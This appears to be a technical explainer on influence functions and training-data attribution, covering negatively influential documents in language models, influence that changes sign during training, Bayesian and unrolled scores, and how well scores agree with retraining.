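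A document from a code source may not contain code, so for the smaller model the researchers also checked what the documents contained. They took the 5,000 most positive and 5,000 most negative documents for each reasoning question, then kept the 500 from each group that recurred most often across questions. Code made up the vast majority of both sets of 500 but only a small part of random samples. This selection favours documents that affect many questions, so the most negative documents for any single question may be more varied.

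### What is known about the opponents

For all 20 slope questions on the larger model, and for 16 of 20 on the smaller one, Ruis and colleagues found documents among the 100 strongest proponents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation. They also asked an even larger model, Command R+, to characterise how the top 500 documents related to each reasoning question, but they did not do this for the bottom 500. They say future work could examine which kinds of code are positively influential and which are negatively influential.

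While looking for documents that contain the answers, the researchers found both steps of one arithmetic answer in two separate documents. One of these ranked 4,997,351st out of 5 million, among the 3,000 most negative. So a document can contain a correct step of the working and still count strongly against the answer, much like the invented encyclopedia passage that stated "Canberra" but counted against it.

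Similar questions also largely share their opponents. When two questions needed the same procedure and had answers in the same format, the scores of all 5 million documents often correlated at around 0.9. Strongly negative scores affect this correlation as much as strongly positive ones, so the same documents must oppose both answers. For one pair of control questions, about a slope and bananas on a tree, the negative scores correlated more closely (0.44) than the positive ones (about 0.2). Ruis and colleagues suggest that some documents may oppose a whole type of answer.

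Negative influence was about as concentrated as positive influence, judging by their plots, though they fitted a power law only to the top 500 documents. The size of negative influence differed unexpectedly between the two models. The web post compares the 50,000 most negative scores for questions that both models answered. The larger model's scores were on average 1.53 times the size of the smaller model's on reasoning questions, but only 0.85 times on factual questions. For the most positive scores, the ratio was instead higher on factual questions (1.9) than on reasoning questions (1.3).

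### Do code documents simply have large gradients?

If code is hard to predict, its gradients could be large enough to put code documents at both ends of every ranking, much as the mislabelled 3 ranked high for many different 4s.

The paper contains two pieces of evidence against this. First, Ruis and colleagues normalised the gradients before counting the sources, dividing each score by the length of the document's gradient. Second, the size of a document's gradient does not depend on the question, so if size were the cause, code should also have been common at both ends of the factual rankings, but it was scarce there.

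A subtler version remains after normalisation, because the inverse Hessian can still magnify a gradient of ordinary length that lies along a flat direction, as it did for the four children in the hospital data. Some of the gradients from code may well lie along such directions, since code has symbols and syntax that most web text lacks.

Repeating the count with *RelatIF*, which also normalises away this magnification, would test the idea. If it is right, code should largely disappear from both ends of the ranking. But magnification explains only why the scores are so large. To explain which questions they are large for, the gradients of maths answers must still overlap with those of code more than the gradients of factual answers do.

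### A competing procedure or a competing format

If code resembles worked mathematics inside the network, some code documents will be strong proponents and others strong opponents, depending on whether their next tokens agree with those in the answer.

The disagreement could be about the procedure. One of the strongest proponents is a JavaScript function that divides the difference in $y$ by the difference in $x$. A function that divided them the other way round would presumably oppose the answer. The disagreement could also be only about format. The model writes "5 - 3 = 2" in its working, whereas in a program "5 - 3" is more likely to be followed by a bracket or the end of a line. Training on such a program would make the equals sign less likely, even though the program is correct.

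Several results support format as an explanation. The control questions need no calculation, yet code and StackExchange were over-represented at both ends of their rankings too. On the smaller model, two slope answers with the same steps and result but different line breaks had scores that correlated at only 0.55. Ruis and colleagues also note that the numbers in an answer hardly seem to affect the correlations.

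The formula suggests why. A token contributes to the query's gradient in proportion to its residual, and the numbers in an easy calculation have small residuals. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.99 after "5 - 3 =", the residual is $-0.01$. If it opens the answer with "First" after giving that word a probability of 0.4, the residual is $-0.6$, or 60 times as large. These probabilities are invented, but any model that assigns higher probabilities to its arithmetic than to its phrasing will have the same imbalance. A document can then get a strongly negative score because it makes the model's wording less likely, even if it has almost no effect on whether the model calculates correctly.

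Computing influence on the number tokens alone could separate the two cases. If code remained at the negative end, a competing procedure would be the better explanation. Artificial documents like the ones Grosse and colleagues wrote about Astrobia would test this more directly. One document could contain a correct slope function in an unfamiliar layout, and another a wrong function in the layout of the model's own answer. Comparing their scores would show whether correctness or layout matters more.

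### Noise in the tails

Large errors collect at the top and bottom of a ranking of 5 million estimates, and errors are as likely to be negative as positive. For one slope question on the larger model, the document with the most positive influence was a page about a lunar eclipse seen from a Pacific island in 1946. Ruis and colleagues found no other question with an unrelated document in first place, but they noticed seemingly irrelevant documents more often in the larger model's rankings. They say it is unclear whether such documents are noise or have a real effect.

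Noise alone can make a source heavily overrepresented at both ends of the ranking if its scores are even modestly less precise than the others'. Suppose that no document has any real influence, that the errors follow a bell curve, and that code makes up 5% of the sample and has errors 1.5 times as large as those for other text. Code would then make up about 86% of the documents scoring more than four standard deviations above zero, measured by the errors for other text. That is 17 times its share of the sample, and the share would be the same among documents scoring more than four standard deviations below zero.

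Noise of this kind would not normally depend on the question, and the factual rankings again count against it. The smaller model's rankings are also evidence against it, because code filled both ends of them even though the researchers saw no irrelevant documents there. Independent errors also could not produce correlations of 0.9 between questions. Errors in the Hessian could, since every query for a given model uses the same estimate of it. In a test on a small model, the approximations that Ruis and colleagues added to make the computation feasible lowered the correlation with a fuller calculation to 0.93. That is high overall, but the remaining differences could still change which documents rank at the extremes.

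Scores from the two models for the same question had an average correlation of 0.02. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model relies on very different data, but noise would also lower the correlation. A better check would be to re-estimate the Hessian from a different sample of documents, or train a second model of the same size, and see whether the same code documents rank at the bottom again.

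Similarity with a split in sign fits the evidence best, because it is the only explanation that accounts for the contrast between maths and factual questions. The other two explanations may still add to the factors. It is unclear whether the opposing code differs from the answers in method or only in layout.

### The retraining check

Ruis and colleagues tested their scores by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a model, scored its training examples for 50 validation examples, and removed the $k$ examples with the highest scores. They then fine-tuned the original model five more times with different random seeds. For comparison, they removed random examples or those ranked highest by a simple form of TracIn.

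Two of the experiments used a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters and measured its accuracy on DROP and RACE, two reading-comprehension benchmarks. Another used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) with Wikipedia passages from the Wikitext-2 dataset, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. In all three, removing the highest-scoring examples hurt performance more than removing random ones. A fourth experiment, also on the Wikipedia passages, tested the examples with the most negative scores. The results for the largest $k$ were as follows.

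| Experiment | $k$ | Random | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, accuracy, highest scores | 2,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE, accuracy, highest scores | 2,500 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Wikitext-2, perplexity, highest scores | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| Wikitext-2, perplexity, lowest scores | 300 | 24.85 | 23.94 | 23.32 |

The 7-billion-parameter model was therefore retrained only with its proponents removed. No experiment removed code or measured the effect on maths questions, and none retrained a model from the start of pretraining, which Ruis and colleagues call too expensive. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) did vary the start of pretraining, and found that beginning with as little as 0.1% abstract procedural data let models reach the same loss on ordinary text with 55% of the usual data. This supports the view that procedures help, but the experiment involved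 no opponents.

The experiment on the lowest scores is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Ruis and colleagues describe it as removing the most negative examples, after which perplexity fell further than with either comparison method. However, removing 50 random passages gave a perplexity of 27.40 here and 22.09 in the experiment on the highest scores, although the procedure should be the same in both. The random baseline also improved as $k$ grew, which would mean that removing more data helped. Both results make sense if $k$ is the number of passages kept rather than removed, and a figure caption does describe the experiment as retaining the top ones. In that case, fine-tuning on the 300 highest-scoring passages worked better than fine-tuning on 300 random ones. This selection excluded the strongest opponents but also thousands of passages with scores near zero, so the improvement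 cannot be attributed to removing the opponents.

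## Examples whose influence changes sign during training

Ruis and colleagues scored their documents with a model that had finished pretraining. But an influence score depends on the residuals of two examples and on how similarly the network processes them, and both change as the network learns. A training example can therefore have a positive influence on a query early in training and a negative one later.

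### A dog that helps a sparrow, then hinders it

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, demonstrated this with a small network that learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The 15 features form a hierarchy, in which some belong to all eight and others only to animals, mammals or a single species. Saxe and colleagues had shown that such a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

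Each input only identifies the object, so no two inputs overlap, and objects can influence one another only through the network's hidden layer. For the weights out of that layer, the product of two gradients is again the product of the residuals times a similarity, in this case between the hidden activations.

A simplified example with three features ("animal", "mammal" and "bird") shows how the sign can change. The query is a sparrow and the training example is a dog.

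- Early in training, the network predicts about 0 for every feature. The dog's residuals are $-1$, $-1$ and 0, and the sparrow's are $-1$, 0 and $-1$. Their product is $+1$, so the dog supports the sparrow.
- Later, the network knows what animals have in common but not how mammals differ from birds, so it predicts 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for both. The dog's residuals are 0, $-0.5$ and $+0.5$, and the sparrow's are 0, $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. The product is $-0.5$, so the dog opposes the sparrow.
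- Once the network can tell mammals from birds, these residuals shrink to zero and the influence disappears.

In the middle stage, the network still represents the two animals almost identically, so training on the dog also pushes the prediction for the sparrow towards "mammal", which is wrong. This makes the dog a strong opponent of the sparrow.

The measurements matched this pattern. The dog supported the sparrow while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, and opposed it while the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. The dog supported the cat most strongly around epoch 3,000 of 10,000 and opposed it most strongly around epoch 6,000.

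Lee and colleagues checked these results by retraining the network without the dog and comparing its losses on the other objects with the original network's throughout training. They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Doing so around epoch 6,000 reduced the loss on the cat most, and doing so around epoch 3,000 increased it most.

With enough training, the network should fit every remaining object almost exactly, with or without the dog in the training set. Leave-one-out retraining would then show that the dog has almost no effect on the sparrow if we compared only the final losses.

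### Influence as a covariance

Lee and colleagues mainly used the Bayesian influence function because a half-trained network is not at a minimum. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the function to individual neural networks. The method samples many parameter settings near the trained model, records the loss on each example at each setting, and measures how the losses vary together, so it doesn't need the inverse Hessian.

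The method gives every parameter setting $\theta$ a probability:

$$p_\epsilon(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i L(z_i,\theta) - \epsilon L(z_m,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2\Big).$$

Settings that fit the training data and lie close to the trained parameters $\theta^s$ are the most probable. Here $\epsilon = 1$ corresponds to one extra copy of $z_m$. Increasing $\epsilon$ shifts probability towards settings with a low loss on $z_m$. If those settings tend to have a high loss on the query, the average query loss rises. Differentiating at $\epsilon = 0$ gives the exact rate:

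$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-L(z_q,\theta)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_m,\theta),\,L(z_q,\theta)\big).$$

The left side is the change in the query's average log-probability, so a negative covariance means the training example is an opponent. Both papers use the opposite sign. Suppose the query is a 4, the training example is a 9 that looks like that 4, and there are five equally probable settings.

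| Setting | Loss on the 9 | Loss on the 4 | Product of deviations from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | $-0.06$ |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | $-0.01$ |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | $-0.01$ |
| E | 0.5 | 0.3 | $-0.06$ |

The average loss is 0.3 on the 9 and 0.6 on the 4, and the average of the last column, the covariance, is $-0.028$. An extra copy of the 9 should therefore lower the 4's log-probability by 0.028. To check this, we can multiply the probability of each setting by $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is its loss on the 9, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. This raises the average loss on the 4 from 0.6 to 0.628.

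When the loss is bowl-shaped, this method gives the influence formula up to a constant. The inverse Hessian then describes how the sampled settings scatter around the lowest point, and each example's loss changes by its gradient times the displacement from that point, so the covariance of the two losses is proportional to $\nabla L(z_q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m)$. Kreer and colleagues prove that the ordinary influence score is the leading term of their score.

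To draw samples, Lee and colleagues take noisy training steps from the trained model, with a pull that keeps the parameters near their original values. The strength of this pull, $\gamma$, is part of the score's definition, and there is no settled rule for choosing it. For the figure on the eight living things, they used the sampling settings that agreed best with retraining, which makes that agreement weaker evidence for the method. But they also derived the influence mathematically for this network and found the same sign changes.

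On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores had about the same linear datamodeling score as EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation that Grosse and colleagues used. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, they did worse than EK-FAC.

Lee and colleagues also use the covariance to predict when signs will change. They suppose that a model in training moves from one kind of solution to another, and that during the move the probability is split between the two in shares $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance then has an extra term,

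$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{m,U}-\mu_{m,V})\,(\mu_{q,U}-\mu_{q,V}),$$

where $\mu_{m,U}$ is the average loss on the training example under the old solution, and so on. This term is largest when the shares are equal. For example, if the new solution lowers the training example's loss by 0.4 and raises the query's by 0.2, the term reaches $0.25 \times 0.4 \times (-0.2) = -0.02$. An example whose influence is otherwise $+0.01$ would become an opponent during the move and a proponent again after it.

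The dog's negative influence on the sparrow must come from the covariance within one kind of solution, as in the example with three features. The extra term cannot explain it, because learning to tell mammals from birds lowers the loss on both animals, which makes the term positive.

### Brackets and repeated phrases

The language-model experiments used Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model with public copies from throughout its training. Lee and colleagues took 600 sequences of 55 tokens and classified the tokens by role, such as opening brackets, closing brackets, parts of words and repeated patterns. They calculated the correlation between the losses for every pair of tokens, then averaged the correlations for each pair of classes.

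Opening and closing brackets had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but this influence soon became negative. Perhaps the model first learns that brackets of any kind are likely in some places, so learning one kind also makes the other more likely. Once it has to choose between them, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other.

The size of these sign changes appears only in plots of the averages, not as numbers in the text, so the experiment is better evidence for their direction and timing than for how much they matter. The averages also hide differences between types of bracket. As training went on, opening and closing brackets of the same type could support each other if they were curly, square or angle brackets, but not if they were parentheses. Lee and colleagues suggest that the support may arise because these brackets come in pairs.

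A more direct test of the importance of timing used induction, a model's ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A model with 3 million parameters was trained several times from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. Each run multiplied the loss on tokens in repeated patterns by four during a different window of 500 steps.

When these examples got extra weight early in training, the model learned induction later or not at all. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 made little difference. When it began at step 4,000 or 5,000, the components responsible for induction formed as early as step 5,000, compared with about 7,000 without it. The same kind of example can hinder or help, depending on when it gets extra weight, and the Bayesian scores of the unmodified model indicated which would happen. All the runs shared one starting point, so it is unclear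 how much the timings would vary with another.

### Scores that stop predicting

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined five assumptions behind influence scores. They found ways around four of them, which concern the bowl-shaped loss, the stability of the inverse Hessian, the path of training, and the adding up of separate training steps. The fifth, that a small change in an example's weight leads to a proportionally small change in the final parameters, fails as training continues.

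They proved a limit on how far apart two training runs can drift if one weights the data slightly differently. With $S$ for the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the distance is at most

$$C\epsilon\, S\,\big(1 + e^{2AS}\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the change in weight, $C$ measures how much it changes the gradients, and $A$ limits how sharply the loss and its gradients vary. An upper limit could be far too pessimistic, so they also measured the drift. They continued training BERT, a language model, on a sentiment classification task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with extra weight on 16 examples. In both cases the distance grew exponentially with $S$, steeply at first and then more slowly.

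They then tested how this drift affects the scores. Starting from a saved copy of each model, they lowered the weight of one training example by 0.01 and continued training, using the same batch order as an unmodified run. They did this for 32 training examples and compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the scores from the saved copy.

For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed near zero. For the ResNet, it peaked at only about 0.3 with TracIn and faded more slowly. It also faded for T5 and a vision transformer. An example may still affect the query long after this point, but the old score no longer predicts the size or direction of the effect.

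Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence scores should guide only brief fine-tuning. To correct a wrong prediction, they took the 50 strongest opponents of the wrong answer and fine-tuned on them for up to 50 steps. On the sentiment task, this worked much better than a baseline that relabelled random examples of the wrongly predicted class. That task has two classes, so every opponent of the wrong answer supports the right one. The method failed on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, because only 54% of the opponents had the correct label.

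### Following the path of training

Instead of looking only at the final model, one can follow a training example's effect through the steps that came after it. This is called unrolling. If the model saw $z_m$ at step $k$ and training ended at step $T$, the estimated effect of that one step on the query's log-probability is proportional to

$$\eta_k\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=k+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k),$$

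where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ the Hessian at step $t$. The training gradient comes from the moment when the model saw the example. Each later step multiplies the change by $I - \eta_t H_t$, which largely undoes it in steep directions and leaves it almost intact in flat ones.

This can reverse the sign even if the gradients stay the same. In the earlier two-parameter example, the plain product of the gradients was $+0.5$, and the inverse Hessian changed it to $-0.83$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the product is still $+0.007$ after six more steps, but it is $-0.03$ after seven and $-0.10$ after ten. Later steps erase the gradients' agreement along the steep direction, but their disagreement along the flat one remains.

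If every step of a long run includes the example, and the gradients and the Hessian do not change, the contributions add up to $-0.83$. Unrolling and the influence formula then agree exactly. TracIn leaves out the product in the brackets because, as Schioppa and colleagues point out, its derivation ignores how a changed step affects later ones. It would therefore add $+0.5$ at every step and classify the example as a proponent.

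Exact unrolling requires keeping the parameters from every step, which is impractical for large models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, an approximation that divides training into segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as roughly constant within each one. The paper's experiments therefore needed only six saved copies of the model.

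SOURCE can also handle models trained in several stages. The ordinary formula assumes that the final parameters are the best ones for all the data, but a model later trained on a second dataset often gets worse on the first. Bae, Lin and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models that were trained in stages or had not converged.

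### Errors along the path

In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how accurate unrolling is. To find an example's true effect, they left it out of one training step, ran the rest of training as before and measured the change in loss.

They found that the largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, which averages past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Like the inverse Hessian, this rescaling can change the sign of a score. They derived a formula for AdamW, then compared its scores and the older formula's by their rank correlation with the true effects.

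| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

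The corrected formula was better in every setting, but barely better than chance on MNIST at the highest learning rate. Most of the remaining error came from approximating the change in the parameters as linear, an assumption that Schioppa and colleagues had found to fail. Deng and colleagues examined this error in detail on the MNIST networks and found that it grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps left. For examples seen shortly before the end of training, the ranking within a batch was almost perfect at every learning rate.

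These sign changes matter for choosing training data. Deng and colleagues selected examples by their estimated effect a fixed number of training steps ahead. In an MNIST experiment, the best number of steps was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more error.

### Do the signs agree with scores from the final model?

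Rank correlations and linear datamodeling scores, the main tests of these methods, do not measure whether the signs are correct. The formulas suggest that signs are most likely to agree when the gradients and the Hessian have been stable for a long time before training ends, and least likely to agree when an example's role has changed, as the dog's did.

Suppose a training example adds $0.05$ to a query's log-probability early in training and subtracts $0.02$ later. An unrolled score would be $+0.03$, but a score from the final model could well be negative, because it reflects only the later stage. Both signs would be correct, since the unrolled score measures the example's total effect and the final-model score measures the effect of giving it more weight now.

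Lee and colleagues warn that an example's contributions from different stages of training could cancel out in an unrolled score. The score may still accurately reflect the total effect of removing the example. But a score near zero could mean either that the example is unrelated to the query or that it strongly supported the query at one stage and strongly opposed it at another.

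## Retraining tests: does a negative score predict the right change?

The most direct way to check a negative score is to retrain the model without the training example and see whether the query's answer becomes more likely. Many studies have compared influence scores with retraining, but none of those in this section reports the accuracy of negative scores separately. Most report a single correlation over positive and negative scores. Adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the correlation can be high even when many signs are wrong.

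### Deleting one example

Basu, Pope and Feizi (*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, 2021) compared influence scores with the results of retraining for networks of increasing size. They trained a network, removed one training example, continued training from the trained parameters, and measured the change in loss on a test example.

Their smallest network classified flowers from a few measurements, so they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

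The image classifier experiments used the 40 training images with the most influence on one test image. The rank correlations below are for networks trained with the penalty.

| Network | MNIST, test image with the highest loss | MNIST, test image with the median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
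| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With 40 images, chance produces correlations of about $\pm 0.16$, so some of the ResNet values are hard to tell from zero. The scores were usually more accurate for the test image with the highest loss, probably because its larger residual magnifies every effect on it.

For the smallest classifier, Basu and colleagues also tested 100 training images further down the ranking, around the 30th percentile of the scores. The correlation was much lower than for the 100 highest-scoring images. They did not split either set by sign, but if the same holds among opponents, a mildly negative score is weak evidence of any effect.

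In a test on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was retrained for two more epochs, leaving out one of 50 influential images each time. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was below 0.15 for both test images. When the original model was trained for the same two epochs with no images removed, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other.

Extra training alone can make a training image look like an opponent. If continued training on the full data would lower the loss on a query by 0.679, continued training without a helpful image will probably lower it too. A fair comparison needs a control run that continues for the same time on the full data.

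### Why one sign can take thousands of runs

A control run doesn't remove the randomness of training. Suppose a training example lowers the log-probability of the query's answer by 0.02, and this log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. Both numbers are invented, but an effect of 0.02 from one example would be large for a language model.

We train $n$ models with the example and $n$ without it, then compare the two averages. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5^2/n}$. For the effect to equal two standard errors, we need

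$$0.02 = 2\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{8 \times 0.25}{0.0004} = 5{,}000.$$

Checking one example takes 5,000 runs per condition, or 10,000 in total. The 5,000 runs on the full data can serve as the control for other examples, but each new deletion needs another 5,000. With 20 runs per condition, the measured sign would be right only about 55% of the time.

Using the same initialisation and data order for the runs with and without the example may reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the randomness cancels. If the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of 0.05, 25 pairs would be enough. How much of the randomness cancels depends on how quickly the two runs drift apart after the missing example changes a training step.

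Removing a group of examples takes even fewer retraining runs. If 100 opponents each have an effect of $-0.02$ and the effects add up, removing all of them raises the log-probability by 2. One run per condition would show the right sign more than 99% of the time. For this reason, Basu and colleagues recommend group tests for large models. But a group test measures only the total effect, so the predicted sign could still be wrong for some of the 100 examples.

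### Retraining that disagrees with itself

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much the results of leave-one-out retraining depend on chance. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and calculated the influence of each training image on 200 test images. Then they repeated the calculation, changing the random initialisation, the order of the data and the batch size one at a time.

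The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores from two such models.

| Method | New initialisation | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn, from saved copies | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

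Retraining was almost as unstable as influence functions, even though K and Søgaard used the same initialisation for the models trained with and without the example. This is partly because the classifiers reached 95% to 100% accuracy, so removing one of 1,000 images probably changed very little, and most of the ranking was noise. Two initialisations agreed on 19% of the highest-scoring tenth of images for retraining and 26% for influence functions, compared with 10% expected by chance.

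Retraining is a poor standard for judging a single score when two retraining experiments give the same example opposite signs, because no method can match both.

Stable methods are not necessarily accurate either. A rule that scored every image with the query's label $+1$ and every other image $-1$ would be perfectly stable, but it would get the sign wrong for the 7s that had a negative influence on another 7 in Koh and Liang's experiment. Representer points are stable for a similar reason, because when the features are never negative, the labels determine the sign of every score.

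K and Søgaard proposed averaging scores over many models, and compared the averages from two separate sets of 20 models. For retraining, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two averages was 0.60, but the rank correlation was only 0.13. On a second dataset, with handwritten As and Bs, both were close to zero. Based on the noise calculation, this is probably because 20 runs are far too few when most of the effects are tiny. Averaging did not help influence functions, whose correlations stayed near zero. K and Søgaard used the exact inverse Hessian and found that small changes in damping changed the scores a lot.

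They also planted 100 mislabelled images with a small visual trigger and checked whether the averaged scores ranked them as the most influential for test images with the same trigger. All the methods succeeded on MNIST, but influence functions and representer points failed on the letters. Each test image with the trigger was a 0 labelled "1", so ordinary 0s should have negative scores for it. The test measured only whether the planted images had the highest scores, not whether the 0s had negative ones.

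### What a score means when training is random

Distributional attribution defines an example's influence as the change it makes to the distribution of outcomes over all training runs, since each run can give a different model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn in *Under the Influence* that leave-one-out results are highly sensitive to randomness in retraining, citing work on distributional attribution by Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

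Under this definition, an example can be an opponent on average without being one in any single model. Suppose 90% of training runs produce a model that gives the query's answer a probability of 0.9, and the other 10% produce one that gives it 0.1. Adding a training example raises the share of runs that produce the second model to 15% without changing either model. The average log-probability falls by $0.05 \times \ln 9$, or about 0.11, but an influence score calculated on either model would be zero.

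An example may also oppose the query in a developer's model while similar examples in other runs support it. The score from that model is the relevant one for questions about it, but the average over runs matters more when deciding which data to use in the next training run.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues examined the gap between retraining and influence scores by changing the retraining procedure one part at a time until they reached the influence formula, and measuring how much each change contributed to the gap.

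The first three steps are the differences already described: starting from the trained parameters instead of from scratch (the warm-start gap), damping (the proximity gap) and unfinished training (the non-convergence gap). The other two are errors in the approximation itself. The linearisation error comes from treating the response to removing the example as a straight line. The solver error comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian, which they did using LiSSA, a method that builds up the product in repeated small steps.

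After the first three changes, the procedure computes the PBRF, the effect of reweighting an example while the model otherwise stays close to its current state. The influence score differs from the PBRF only because of linearisation and solver errors.

Bae and colleagues tested image classifiers, regression models, an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input) and a small language model. For each, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and measured the gap between the networks' outputs before and after each change in the procedure. The first three gaps were the largest on every task, and for most networks the other two were at least ten times smaller.

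The non-convergence gap was the largest of the five in the language model, which Bae and colleagues trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting. Longer training shrank this gap in a digit classifier. A stronger penalty on the weights reduced all five gaps, which fits the results of Basu and colleagues. But Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results, whereas the warm-start gap was one of the largest in Bae and colleagues' experiments.

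Stronger damping kept the model closer to its current parameters, which reduced the linearisation error but widened the proximity gap. Removing more data sharply increased the linearisation error. Testing a group of opponents together therefore reduces the noise but increases this error.

These measurements are unsigned distances, so they show how far the outputs moved but not how often the effect on a query was the opposite of the one predicted.

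### Agreement with the PBRF

Bae and colleagues also compared the influence scores with actual changes in test loss. The table gives the rank correlations on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | $-0.08$ | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | $-0.07$ | $-0.51$ | 0.77 |
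| ResNet-20 | $-0.06$ | 0.09 | 0.76 |

If each correlation covers the 20 deletions, chance alone would produce values of about $\pm 0.23$. The scores therefore show no detectable agreement with retraining from scratch, but clear agreement with the PBRF. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions approximate the PBRF well, rather than the effect of retraining that people usually assume they estimate.

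These scores came from LiSSA. Grosse and colleagues later compared EK-FAC scores with the PBRF and found that they tracked it better than plain gradient products did. The evidence on how well EK-FAC predicts retraining is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that in earlier fine-tuning studies, EK-FAC agreed with leave-one-out retraining more closely than a rival approximation did, but plain gradient similarity often did as well as EK-FAC.

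The agreement with the PBRF is good evidence that the formula correctly computes what it is meant to, and indirect evidence that the signs are right. The PBRF is exactly zero when an example's weight doesn't change, so no leftover training effect shifts every result up or down, as one did on ImageNet. A method that tracks the PBRF closely should therefore get the sign right for all but the smallest effects.

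Deleting twenty random images still doesn't test the strongest opponents, because the sample will rarely include the few look-alikes with the wrong label that sit at the bottom of a ranking. Those images also have large gradients, so removing them moves the parameters further and makes the linear approximation less accurate. For LeNet, the ordinary correlation with the PBRF was 0.93 but the rank correlation was only 0.52, which shows that a few examples can dominate a comparison.

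In a linear classifier, predicted falls in log-probability are more reliable than predicted rises. The log-probability of an answer is a concave function of the weights, so for a given change in the weights, the real change in log-probability is never higher than the estimate from the slope. A predicted fall is always a real fall, but a small predicted rise can turn out to be a fall. Deleting an opponent should raise the log-probability, so leave-one-out tests check opponents in the less reliable direction.

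A developer can therefore use the score as it is to find which examples influence the current model, but needs evidence from retraining before deleting an example and training again from scratch.

### What the linear datamodeling score measures

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) avoids the noise of single deletions by removing a large part of the data at once, usually half. For each random subset $S_j$, researchers compare the real output $f_j$ of one or more models trained on it with the sum of the influence scores $\tau_i$ of its examples:

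$$g_j = \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i, \qquad \text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation between } g_j \text{ and } f_j \text{ over the subsets}.$$

The LDS averages the result over many queries. The same trained models can be used to test every method and query, so the LDS takes much less compute than retraining for thousands of separate deletions.

If the true effects of the examples add up and training has no randomness, the ordinary correlation between $g_j$ and $f_j$ equals the correlation between the scores and the true effects over the whole training set. The LDS differs slightly because it is a rank correlation, but it also combines the top, middle and bottom of the ranking in one number.

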